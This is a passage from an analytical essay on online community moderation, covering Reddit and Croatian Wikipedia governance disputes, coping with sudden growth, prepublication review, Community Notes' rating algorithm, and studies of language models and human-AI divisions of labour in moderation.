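An appeal is the natural remedy for an arbitrary decision, as long as someone else decides it. On Reddit, the moderator who made a decision can usually decide the appeal too. In late 2022, three years before Clay's ban, r/Art's moderators removed a picture by the artist Ben Moran because it resembled AI-generated art, which the subreddit prohibits. When Moran objected, a moderator replied that the style looked so much like AI that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted it. The team then stopped Moran from sending further messages.

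The press covered the case, but the moderators refused to reverse the ban, arguing that doing so would let online trolls dictate to the community. Moran was still banned in January 2023. Whether Moran painted the picture was a question of fact that someone outside the team could have investigated, but Reddit's staff had no obligation to do so.

Someone also has to protect users' access to appeals. The moderator who banned Clay blocked him from the only channel where he could ask the team to reconsider. Systems such as AppealMod, which filters out abusive appeals, can save moderators time, but the same team still makes the decision.

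The complaints on Meta-Wiki served as an appeal to people outside the Croatian Wikipedia, and they eventually succeeded. The process was slow partly because few of the outsiders could read Croatian. Independent reviewers generally face this kind of difficulty, because the people who know a community best have often taken part in the dispute. No study appears to have compared how accurately original teams and outsiders decide appeals.

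### Leaving to start a rival community

Anyone can start a new subreddit, so members who dislike their moderators can go elsewhere. This limits moderators' power less than it could, because a rival starts with no members and a less obvious name. People looking for an art forum on Reddit will try r/Art first, and whoever controls it controls access to its 22 million members.

Some dissatisfied editors of Croatian Wikipedia took refuge in the established Serbo-Croatian edition, but having this alternative did little to restrain the administrators they had left. One editor called the Serbo-Croatian edition "invisible" to most Croatian internet users, because search engines favour the national editions. Since 2016 it has averaged about 40 active editors a month, compared with 181 for the Croatian edition.

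Departures may even have helped the group, because the people most likely to leave were those who objected. Each departure made the remaining editors more alike and left fewer votes against the administrators. People can protect themselves by leaving, but this restrains the leaders only if they need those people to stay.

Leaving Reddit altogether is harder still. In July 2023, during a conflict with the company, the moderators of r/malefashionadvice tried to move members to Discord and the newsletter service Substack. Reddit later removed the moderators, according to TweakTown's *Reddit begins to clear house*. Slashdot's *Reddit Users Heckle Search for New Mods* reports that some other moderators moved to Lemmy and Discord, while users mocked the company's search for replacements. Reddit still grew, reaching 116 million daily visitors in late 2025, according to Huffman's post. It might have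 grown faster without the dispute, but the departures didn't threaten its survival.

### When the supervisor has interests too

Letting a higher authority remove moderators could help check their abuses, but it may also make them less able to check that authority. At r/Art, only Reddit could have overruled the head moderator. Reddit is a company with its own interests, though, and moderators have sometimes been a check on it.

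In July 2015, more than 2,000 subreddits closed after Reddit dismissed an employee who worked with moderators. Matias records that the strike forced the company to meet the moderators' demands. Moderators went on strike again in 2023, when Reddit began charging some outside apps for access to its API. Many people used these apps to read or moderate the site, and the charges would force some of them to close. Morris reports in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark* (2023) that nearly 7,200 subreddits had gone dark on 12 June.

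This time the company won. It threatened to replace moderators who kept their communities closed, saying they were breaking its code of conduct. Many communities reopened but kept protesting in other ways. r/Art, for example, accepted only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Other teams marked their subreddits "not safe for work", a label for adult content that kept advertisements off their pages.

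r/MildlyInteresting made that change after a vote of its users. In an account quoted in Techdirt's *Reddit Experiments With Removing Mods, Blocking Attempts To Switch Subs To NSFW* (2023), its moderators described what happened next. The one who announced the change found themselves logged out and unable to get back in. A second moderator posted the announcement, and a staff account removed it and locked that person out as well. Within minutes, the company had removed the entire team without any warning. It later told them that they had received a seven-day suspension, and it eventually reinstated some of them.

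Reddit had a reasonable argument against the closures. When moderators make a subreddit private, everyone else loses access to discussions they helped write, and many of those people may never have supported the protest. A handful of moderators closing a forum of millions looks rather like what happened at r/Art. But the argument is much weaker for r/MildlyInteresting, where the new label threatened Reddit's advertising income and the moderators had asked the users first, so the company overruled the users as well as the moderators.

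In 2024, Reddit took away the blackout as a protest tactic by requiring moderators to get its permission before making an established public community private. Tech.co's *Reddit Moderators Rebel Against a New Anti-Protest Policy* reports that approval is automatic for communities with fewer than 5,000 members or less than 30 days old, and that staff promised to answer other requests within 24 hours. The company said moderators had used the setting to "break the platform", but one commenter quoted by Tech.co thought the real concern was the share price.

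The change protects members from a head moderator who wants to close a forum out of anger, but it also removes the main form of pressure that worked on the company in 2015. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that Reddit owes its success to moderators who come from within their communities, and that platforms do badly when they turn against those moderators. Reddit's growth since 2023 suggests that doing so can cause the company little harm, at least for several years.

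Reddit and Wikipedia have opposite weaknesses in checking moderators. Reddit's staff could remove a whole moderation team in minutes, and they used that power when moderators interfered with the business. Wikipedia's volunteers had no advertising income to protect and usually left each edition to run itself, so they took about nine years to remove a group that was rewriting the history of a concentration camp. A supervisor that can act quickly is safer for members if someone independent can review its decisions, but Reddit moderators can appeal only to the company that removed them.

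## What happens when a community outgrows its moderators?

Platform staff can overwhelm a team of moderators by sending their community many new members. On 7 May 2014, Reddit added r/NoSleep, a subreddit for original horror stories, to the list of communities that every new user joined automatically. The subreddit had taken four years to reach about 240,000 subscribers, and that number doubled in less than a month.

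r/NoSleep had a dozen moderators at the time, or one for every 20,000 subscribers. Keeping that ratio at 2 million subscribers would have taken 100 moderators. New members arrive without any effort by the team, but the team has to find, choose and train each new moderator. Nobody seems to have measured how long this takes. It probably takes months if a team interviews applicants and expects recruits to learn by watching. Meanwhile, the existing moderators have more to do, and more of the members don't know the rules.

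The worst outcome is traditionally called "Eternal September". Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, used to receive a wave of new university students every September. They annoyed the regulars until they learned the customs or left. Then, in 1993 or 1994 (accounts differ), the internet provider America Online gave its customers access, and the newcomers never stopped coming. Many regulars believed this had permanently ruined their communities.

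### How r/NoSleep coped

r/NoSleep was especially vulnerable because its most important rule is easy to break by accident. Everyone has to treat the stories as true, so commenters may not question a story or even praise the writing. But the 12 members, writers and moderators whom Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016) interviewed for *Surviving an "Eternal September"* thought the community had survived without serious damage.

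They gave much of the credit to the moderators, who enforced the rules strictly and consistently. The team had recruited extra moderators before the surge, according to the Community Data Science Collective's summary of the study. Its members also used a private subreddit to coordinate decisions and edit each other's draft announcements.

Ordinary members did much of the work too. They reported comments that broke the rules and voted them down until Reddit's software hid them, so the moderators didn't have to deal with each one quickly. AutoModerator handled obvious violations, and a reminder of the rules appeared in the box where people typed their comments. Another tool allowed each writer only one story every 24 hours, which limited the disruption any newcomer could cause.

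The moderators tightened the rules after the surge, for example by banning stories about demons and vampires. The ban annoyed established writers who thought they could make such stories believable, and one writer said he contributed less as a result. Only one of the 12 people interviewed called himself a former member, so the study may have missed those who disliked the changes most.

The subscriber count also exaggerates how much the moderators' work grew. It passed 2 million within a year, according to the summary. *Online moderation*, another of the group's pages, puts it at over 3 million after little more than a year. But most subscribers were subscribed automatically, and many may never have read a story. The number of people who commented each month jumped when r/NoSleep joined the list, then grew by only about 8% over the following year.

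### Ten communities after sudden growth

That last figure comes from *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017), which analysed more than 45 million comments from r/NoSleep and nine other subreddits that Reddit had added to its automatic list. Communities usually grow for reasons that also affect their quality, which makes it hard to isolate the effects of growth. Here, Reddit caused the growth and chose when it began.

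Lin and colleagues compared the year before each subreddit joined the list with the first six months after it joined and the 12 months after that. The average comment's score, its upvotes minus its downvotes, fell by 0.35 points in the first six months but rose to 0.30 points above its original level in the following 12. Complaints about bad posts became slightly less common, and the subreddits' topics didn't become more like those of Reddit as a whole. But discussion became concentrated in a smaller share of posts.

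The recovery in scores is weaker evidence than it looks. A larger audience casts more votes, so a comment of the same quality can get a higher score. Newcomers may also have outvoted dissatisfied regulars; the researchers did not separate the two groups. Scores rose steadily even on r/Facepalm, which never joined the list.

Scores were 0.61 points higher in months when moderators removed more than about 10% of comments. Lin and colleagues also credit strong moderation with keeping complaints down, but the effect they report is not statistically significant. Kiene and Hill (2017), in *Testing Our Theories About Surviving an "Eternal September"*, welcomed Lin and colleagues' study as support for their explanation of r/NoSleep's survival. The study suggests that r/NoSleep was not a rare exception. But it didn't measure how well the moderators had prepared or whether members shared a sense of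 community, so those parts of the explanation remain largely untested.

Reddit also chose communities that were already successful, and smaller ones may cope less well. *Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (2022), a study of r/antiwork, cites research by Chan and colleagues showing that spikes in membership disrupt small communities more than large ones.

Lin and colleagues suggest a simple model of how far such growth goes. If a fraction p of active users leaves each month and c new ones arrive, then

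next month's users = (1 − p) × this month's users + c

The community stops growing when arrivals equal departures. If c people arrive each month and a fraction p of users leave, this happens at c ÷ p users. With 10,000 arrivals a month and a fifth of users leaving, the community settles at 50,000. If Reddit then triples the arrivals to 30,000, the community almost doubles within three months and eventually settles at 150,000. The researchers offer the model only as a guide for future work, but it suggests that moderators should recruit for the size at which the community will settle, which may be much larger than its size when they first fall behind on the queue.

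### Holding edits back on Wikipedia

Moderators who can't check everything in time can stop new material from appearing until they have reviewed it. Several Wikipedia editions do this with software called FlaggedRevs, which divides editors into trusted and untrusted groups. Trusted editors' changes appear immediately, while everyone else's wait in a queue. Readers see the last approved version of the article until a reviewer approves, rejects or corrects the change. People without accounts are always untrusted. Account holders become trusted automatically, which on the German edition takes at least 300 edits and 30 comments explaining them.

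For *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 editions for a year before and a year after each one introduced the software. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the months before a change and tests whether the figures then depart from it:

monthly figure = the edition's own trend + β₁ × (system on) + β₂ × (system on × month) + error

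"System on" is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards, so β₁ measures the immediate jump and β₂ the change in slope. The researchers expressed each edition's figures in standard deviations, a measure of how much they normally varied, so that large editions didn't dominate the results. The study had no comparison group of editions without FlaggedRevs, but the 17 editions introduced it at different times, so a single outside event is unlikely to explain the results.

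| Immediate change, in standard deviations | People without accounts | First-time account holders | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected edits that readers could see | −1.78* | −1.76* | −1.27* |
| All rejected edits | −0.54 | +0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits rejected | −0.08 | +0.10 | −0.33 |
| Total edits | −0.63* | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The asterisks mark results with a p-value below 0.00625, the stricter threshold the researchers adopted because they ran several tests. They write that the fall in total edits by people without accounts misses this threshold, but its p-value is 0.003, which is below it.

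FlaggedRevs clearly kept vandalism and other bad edits out of sight. This is partly by design, because readers can't see an edit that reviewers reject while it is waiting. But the sharp fall in visible bad edits also shows that reviewers did not approve many edits that somebody later had to undo.

People did not seem to edit more carefully when they knew someone would check their work. Grimmelmann had suggested that prior approval might teach them to, but the share of newcomers' edits that were bad enough to reject barely changed. FlaggedRevs may have taught people little because it didn't notify them when reviewers approved or rejected their edits.

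Under the system, people without accounts made fewer edits, while first-time account holders made about as many as before. Newcomers became slightly less likely to return. Before the change, an estimated 67% of new account holders whose first edits never appeared came back within 60 days, and the system reduced this by about 2%. The study may have missed changes in activity smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

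### The cost of checking first

FlaggedRevs let trusted editors publish immediately, and a small group of veterans makes most of Wikipedia's edits, so these results don't show that a community can check every contribution before publishing it without much downside. Tran and colleagues also didn't measure how much time reviewers spent.

The waiting times suggest that this labour matters a great deal. When the study appeared, German Wikipedia had 19,994 people with the right to review edits, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had 2,422 reviewers, about an eighth as many, and a median wait of more than 13 days, which is more than 150 times as long.

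The two editions differ in other ways, but even a slight shortage of reviewers can cause a long wait. If editors submit 1,000 edits a day and reviewers can check 950, the queue grows by 50 a day and reaches 18,250 edits after a year. A new edit will then wait about 19 days if reviewers take the oldest first. Sudden growth could create such a shortage in a community that previously kept up. If edits were published before review, the same shortage would leave them visible but unchecked.

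FlaggedRevs also created extra work when it was introduced, because the software sent untrusted editors' past changes for review as well as their new ones. In April 2017, the Wikimedia Foundation stopped more editions from adopting it because of technical problems and the staff time needed to configure and maintain it.

Tran and colleagues recommend letting each community decide whose contributions to hold for approval. They also point out that prior approval can let a community accept contributions it would otherwise refuse. For example, Wikipedia blocks edits through Tor, a network that conceals users' identities, although earlier research found that many such edits were valuable. Wikipedia could have reviewers check these edits instead of blocking them.

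### Asking the crowd

A community can also spread decisions among many people without making them all moderators. Slashdot, the technology news site, let randomly chosen users rate comments and asked other users to rate those ratings. Because the raters are chosen at random, a small group cannot keep the job for itself as the administrators of Croatian Wikipedia did. Rating the ratings helps guard against unfair raters, but it takes more labour.

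Crowd voting can also favour whatever the majority already believes. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), is designed to avoid this. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. Readers see a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the core algorithm in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name. It treats a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

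predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

μ reflects how generous raters are overall, and iᵤ how generous this rater is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers only from past ratings. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. iₙ is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms, and it determines whether readers see the note.

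The software chooses the values that make its predictions as accurate as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on μ, iᵤ and iₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms. The software therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can, and iₙ is high only if people with different viewpoints like the note. In the 2022 version, a note needed at least five ratings and an iₙ of 0.40 or more to appear.

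To see how this differs from counting votes, suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and 90% of them have a viewpoint of +1 and the other 10% have −1.

| | iₙ | fₙ | Helpful ratings from the majority | Helpful ratings from the minority | Helpful ratings overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Note B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% | 60% | 78% |

An earlier version of the system required 84% of ratings to be helpful, so it would have shown only note A. The newer algorithm shows only note B.

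The software then excludes anyone for whom fewer than 66% of early ratings matched its provisional verdicts, and calculates everything again. This removes careless raters, but it could also remove someone who is right when most others are wrong.

In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, people who saw notes chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. The researchers worked for Twitter and used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the effect of the one chosen. A later survey, with a different selection of notes, found an effect of 26%.

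### Few notes, many hours later

Most Community Notes on X are never displayed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. Only 10.0% were ever displayed, and 30.2% of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so about 7% of all notes stayed up. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had been broadly declining since May 2024. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined notes up to May 2026 and found that 9.0% of recent human-written notes had achieved helpful status.

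Many misleading posts may never get a note. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examines 29,294 posts that users asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. Volunteers had written notes on 15.6% of them, and X displayed a note on 3.3%. But X does not display notes that confirm a post is accurate, and Grok judged about half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict to be accurate. Many of these posts would therefore have had no visible note even if every misleading post had received one.

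The shortage of raters seems to be getting worse. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that the number of notes grew by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while ratings per note fell by 35%. These figures imply that the total number of ratings rose by only about 3%. AI programs can now submit notes too, which gives people more to rate.

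Notes also arrive late. Arora and colleagues cite a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and the display of its note, while reposts have an average half-life of 6.25 hours. If reposting declined steadily at that rate, about 87% of reposts would happen before the note appeared. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) found in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62.0% on average. If that reduction applies only after a note appears, a note with the median delay would prevent roughly 8% of a post's total reposts.

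Faster voting would remove only part of the delay. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that, for posts about health, the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to write and a verdict took another 7.2 hours. It also found that 87.9% of the notes never received enough ratings for a verdict.

Reusing notes could save some of this labour, because the same false claims often reappear. Arora and colleagues looked for 340 claims from X on Bluesky, a similar network, and found 140. Of the 916 matching posts, 438 appeared after X already had a helpful note. But when software matched notes to posts, more than a quarter of its matches were wrong.

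Requiring agreement also gives organised groups a way to block notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its 160,000 subscribers to rate one note as unhelpful. The note lost its helpful status after about a day, although the campaign may not have been the cause.

### Comparing the options

No study appears to have compared all the main responses to growth in similar communities. The table combines the evidence above with inferences from how each option works.

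| Option | Speed | Main errors | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More moderators | Slow to recruit, but quick to act once trained | Inconsistent decisions | Recruitment, training and coordination |
| Prior approval | Stops harm early, but good contributions may wait hours or weeks | Wrongly rejected contributions | One check for every held item, even if harmless |
| Later review | Publishes at once, but harm lasts until someone acts | Harmful items that nobody reports | Mostly limited to suspicious items |
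| Crowd judgement | Often many hours when it requires broad agreement | Items without a verdict; organised voting | A little from each of many people |
| Local autonomy | Depends on each community's team | Capture; different rules in different places | Each community supplies its own moderators |

Weld and colleagues found that members spoke less positively about moderators where each moderator had more work, so adding moderators may improve members' opinions of the team. Local autonomy can keep up with growth if each new community brings its own moderators, but a single community can still outgrow its team, as r/NoSleep did. r/NoSleep solved this by combining more moderators, later review, votes by members and a limit on how fast people could post.

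A company can add AI agents faster than a subreddit can gain members, because starting another copy of a program takes very little time. The company could limit how many actions each agent takes per day, much as r/NoSleep limited stories, so that the total stays within what its overseers can check. It could also copy FlaggedRevs by checking only the agents or actions it has least reason to trust. But an agent's good record may mean little after its developer replaces the underlying model, a change with no equivalent for a Wikipedia editor who has made 300 edits.

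A delay can also disrupt an agent more than a Wikipedia editor. While an edit waits for review, readers still have the previous version and the editor can do something else. An agent that needs permission to continue may do nothing until it gets an answer, so even German Wikipedia's two-hour wait would make the agent useless for many jobs. The 18-hour delay of Community Notes rules out that kind of voting for individual commands, but a company could still use such voting to settle the rules its agents follow, since there is usually time to consult people who disagree before an agent starts work.

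## What should AI decide in moderation, and what should people decide?

Moderators handed routine decisions to software long before language models could interpret a written rule. These programs dealt with obvious problems quickly, but people still had to configure them, correct their mistakes and take over when they failed.

### Keyword filters and a vandalism bot

Jhaver, Birman and colleagues studied AutoModerator by working as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewing 16 moderators (*Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*, 2019). MIT Technology Review, citing the study, reported that about 22% of all submissions to Reddit between March and October 2018, or 17.4 million posts, were removed.

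The filters match keywords without regard to context, so members discussing Donald Trump's recorded remark about grabbing women could lose their posts for quoting it. They then had to ask a moderator to restore the posts.

Besides reviewing what AutoModerator catches, moderators often have to answer complaints about its removals, according to *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024). They also have to keep updating its rules as people change how they write, and *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) concludes that AutoModerator doesn't necessarily reduce their workload. *ModSandbox* (2023) presents a tool that lets moderators try a rule on existing posts and suggests where the rule is likely to go wrong.

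Wikipedia's ClueBot NG acts more independently, undoing edits it classifies as vandalism without waiting for a person. Any administrator can switch it off by editing a single page, according to its user page, *User:ClueBot NG*.

ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used these breakdowns as natural experiments. Without the bot, reverting edits took almost twice as long. People and other tools reverted a smaller share of edits during the breakdowns, but they eventually caught up. The bot's main contribution was therefore speed, which matters because readers see vandalism until somebody removes it.

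The bot had been running for less than a year, so Wikipedia's volunteers had recent practice at doing its job. The study can't show how well they would cope if the bot failed after working reliably for a decade.

*Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017), about the database that supports Wikipedia, distinguishes between sorting edits for people to review and reverting them automatically. Sorting needs high recall, meaning that the software should flag most of the damaging edits. Its precision, the share of flagged edits that really are damaging, can be fairly low because a person will check them. Automatic reverting needs high precision because nobody checks the edits first.

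### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit is moving from pattern matching to language models. Its Rules Hub uses a model to judge whether a post or comment breaks the intent of a subreddit's rule (Horne, 2026, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*). In the cycling subreddit from the first section, AutoModerator could catch a repair shop's name if it was on a list. Rules Hub might also recognise that a review of an unlisted shop reads like an advertisement, but it couldn't tell that the reviewer owned the shop unless the information it received indicated this.

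Moderators decide which rules the software enforces and choose one of three responses to a suspected violation:

- **Queue:** the software sends the post to the moderation queue.
- **Filter:** the software hides the post until a moderator decides.
- **Remove:** the software takes the post down without human review.

Moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and read logs of why the system acted. Reddit also promised data on how each rule performs, in a statement quoted in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026). Hutchinson warns that false alarms may increase as moderators become more removed from the decisions. This is much more likely under the third setting than the first.

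In August 2026, after moderators from more than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub, Reddit made it available to all new subreddits and said a wider release would follow later that year. The company said it wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. According to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Rules Hub and two related tools will eventually take over AutoModerator's enforcement work but not its other functions. Reddit promised not to change existing enforcement until it had tested the replacements with moderators.

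Reddit doesn't appear to have published error rates from the trial, so the best evidence about this kind of system comes from tests of other language models.

### How well do models recognise harmful content?

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked language models whether to flag about 1,400 items from seven existing collections, roughly half of them harmful and half harmless. The table shows five of the models, including two smaller OpenAI models.

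| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Llama flagged a harmless comment about the relief of coming out to one's parents. OLMo allowed a statement that contained no slur but said disabled children should be kept out of public schools. A team that looked only at overall accuracy could miss either kind of mistake.

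On average, programs built for content safety produced fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but some missed many harmful items. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2% of harmful items.

False alarms matter more in a real community than in this test, because far fewer than half of the community's posts are harmful. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 posts are harmful and GPT-5.4-mini makes mistakes at the same rates as in the test. It would catch 403 of the harmful posts but flag about 922 of the 9,500 harmless ones. If software removed everything the model flagged, about 70% of the removals would be wrong.

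Hu combines the two kinds of error into a cost per post:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

π is the share of posts that are harmful, and λ is how many times worse it is to miss a harmful post than to flag a harmless one. If 5% of posts are harmful and both errors are equally bad (λ = 1), removing every post that GPT-5.4-mini flags gives an average loss of about 0.10 per post, compared with 0.05 for removing nothing. At that share of harmful posts, acting on the flags is better only when missing a harmful post is at least 2.3 times as bad as a wrong removal. That may well be true of threats, but probably not of mild rudeness.

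These numbers are only a rough guide to moderation. Several of the collections consist of chatbot prompts instead of community posts, and one contains harmless prompts designed to look dangerous. Ordinary posts would probably cause fewer false alarms.

### Do models understand a community's own rules?

Most subreddit rules concern more than general harm. A test called PluRule pairs Reddit comments from the same discussion, one that broke a particular subreddit rule and one that did not. The model has to name the broken rule or answer that none was broken. A model that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50%.

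*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) compares its results on this test with published scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Given only the comment, GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% at its high setting. It named the correct rule for 40.9% of violations and wrongly flagged 30.8% of acceptable comments as violations. Its best score with the full context was 57.7%, so seeing more of the discussion helped only slightly. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

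The researchers' own experiments tested whether showing a model past moderation decisions would help. They used two "System One Models", Jev and Laya, which read text as a language model does but return a choice and a probability instead of a written answer. For each comment, software found the five most similar comments from the same subreddit and showed the model how moderators had handled them. The model had the full list of rules with or without these examples.

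| Test | Jev with rules only | Jev with rules and past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| PluRule, full test set | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| PluRule, six large subreddits | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% |

Past decisions seem to contain information that moderators leave out of their written rules. But Laya improved by only 1.4 percentage points on the full PluRule test and got 1.4 points worse in the six large subreddits, so a team can't assume that examples will help every model.

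Jev did better at recognising generally unsafe posts from the social network Bluesky. Given past examples, it was right about 87% of the time, compared with 70% for calling every post safe. The PluRule task is harder because the model must also name the correct rule, but the contrast suggests that models recognise general harm more easily than breaches of a particular community's rules.

*VASTU* (2026) tested whether models can recognise the contributions that a particular subreddit values. General-purpose models overlooked many of them and did worse than models trained for the task. A removal system doesn't need this ability to remove spam, but it may need it to tell an eccentric contribution from a bad one.

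The wording of the instructions can also affect the results. In one of Hu's 12 tests, rewording the policy changed whether a model tended to flag too much or too little, and swapping the order of the two answers did so in four. Alipour and colleagues tried eleven versions of their instructions and found that larger models were less sensitive to the differences. A moderator who rewords a rule in Rules Hub should therefore test it again.

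### AI reviewers that reason alike but disagree

If a model can't be trusted with every case, some must go to a person. The simplest way to choose them is to pass on the cases the model is least confident about. When Hu set aside the half of the items that Qwen2.5-32B was least confident about, the model's error rate on the rest fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. OLMo still got 24.7% of the remaining items wrong. Even with Qwen, people would have to review half of the items and would never see the mistakes the model made confidently.

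Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, use disagreement among several AI reviewers instead. The method works in three steps:

1. Five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano read the same comment. Each has instructions to emphasise something different: preventing harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law.
2. Each copy decides whether to keep or remove the comment and writes a justification. Software converts the justifications into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are.
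3. The comment goes to a person if the justifications are similar but the decisions differ.

When reviewers reason similarly but reach different conclusions, they may have noticed the same features of the comment but weighed them differently. In one such case, a commenter complained that unnamed people had "lost touch with reality" and were destroying what others had built. The copies focused on harm and community norms concluded that the comment should be removed, while those focused on free expression and the law concluded that it should stay.

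Wawer and Chudziak tested the method on 1,000 comments that several people had already rated for hate speech. They counted the AI reviewers as agreeing if at least four of the five made the same decision.

| AI reviewers' reasons and decisions | Comments | Average disagreement among people (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Similar reasons, different decisions | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different reasons, different decisions | 635 | 0.73 |
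| Similar reasons, same decision | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different reasons, same decision | 197 | 0.34 |

People disagreed most about the comments in the first row. Looking at the reasons also makes the workload more manageable. The AI reviewers split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so sending all of those to people would save little labour.

The method improves prediction only modestly, however. Given one comment from the quarter that people disagreed about most and one from the rest, it would rank the first higher about 72% of the time, compared with 66% for the AI reviewers' votes alone. The advantage disappeared when all five copies had the same instructions, but remained when the researchers used Claude 4.5 Sonnet or MiniMax M3 instead of GPT-5.4-Nano.

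Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating cases where the AI reviewers agree for similar reasons, but one result doesn't fit this well. People disagreed more about those comments than about the ones where the AI reviewers agreed for different reasons. There were only 41 of them, so this may be chance, but it is a reason to check before automating them.

The study also doesn't show that people would make better decisions about the comments they received. If raters disagree strongly about a comment, and it goes to whichever moderator is on duty, the outcome depends on who that is, unless the team uses such cases to agree on a rule.

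### Four ways to divide the work

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a common proposal in which models handle easy cases automatically and give people reasons to consider on hard ones. Teams can also give people the final say on everything, or only on appeals. The table compares four arrangements. The last column is inferred from what people would still practise, because there appears to be no study of whether moderators lose skill as software takes over.

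| Arrangement | Who bears the errors | What people still see | Do they keep the skill to correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sorts, people decide | Members exposed to what the AI misses; moderators who clear its false alarms | Flagged posts and members' reports | Mostly, if they make up their own minds |
| AI decides, people hear appeals | Authors of wrongly removed posts, and members exposed to what it misses | Removals that somebody contests | Partly, because they see an unusual selection |
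| AI checks people's consistency | Moderators who answer false alarms | All the cases they handled before | Yes |
| AI acts alone on clear violations | Authors of wrongly removed posts | Only what they look up in the logs | Only with deliberate practice |

The AI can still influence decisions in the first arrangement. A reason such as "this comment attacks a group" may help a tired moderator notice something, but a wrong reason that sounds plausible may mislead them. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, is a risk whenever people see the AI's answer first.

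In X's Community Notes, AI can draft notes, but people decide which ones appear. X announced in July 2025 that AI programs could begin writing notes. A program has to earn the ability to submit notes and can lose it if people don't find them helpful. X displays an AI-written note only if it passes the same test with human raters as any other note.

This protects readers from most bad drafts, but it gives more work to raters, who were already in short supply. Raters who keep looking up the sources will stay good at judging notes, though they may get less practice writing them.

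Appeals reveal only some of an AI's mistakes. If one in ten of the 922 wrong removals in the earlier example were appealed, moderators would learn about 92 of them and the other 830 would go unnoticed. The 97 harmful posts that the model missed would produce no appeals, so the team would depend on members to report them. Authors also can't appeal a removal if nobody tells them about it.

Having AI check moderators' decisions may improve those decisions, though it doesn't save moderators any work at first. Venire, for example, rechecks unusual decisions. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* proposes an approach borrowed from academic peer review, in which a model reads moderators' written decisions and looks for vague criticism, misunderstandings or an unprofessional tone. The main risk is that moderators will start to follow the AI's predictions to avoid being questioned,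 even when they have noticed something new.

AI saves the most labour and stops harm soonest when it acts alone on clear violations, but this also removes the easy cases from which new moderators learn. A training queue that Reddit introduced in March 2026 could partly replace those cases. New moderators practise on real examples from their subreddit, and experienced ones can attach explanations of difficult decisions, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Experienced moderators could also use the queue to stay in practice, although Reddit designed it for newcomers.

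### Moderators' objections and the cost of refusing

Some moderators object that the new tools don't do what they need. In the newsletter *Reddit mods*, Scott quotes one who called AutoModerator "load bearing" and said Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but said migration was still the goal. This subreddit's experience shows why a team might refuse to give up its existing filters, though it doesn't show how well Rules Hub works elsewhere.

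Other moderators find AI suggestions a nuisance even when a person makes the decision. Reddit now suggests which of a subreddit's standard removal reasons a moderator should use. PiunikaWeb quotes a popular comment that called this "AI crap I have to scroll past" and reports that moderators on phones disliked the clutter most.

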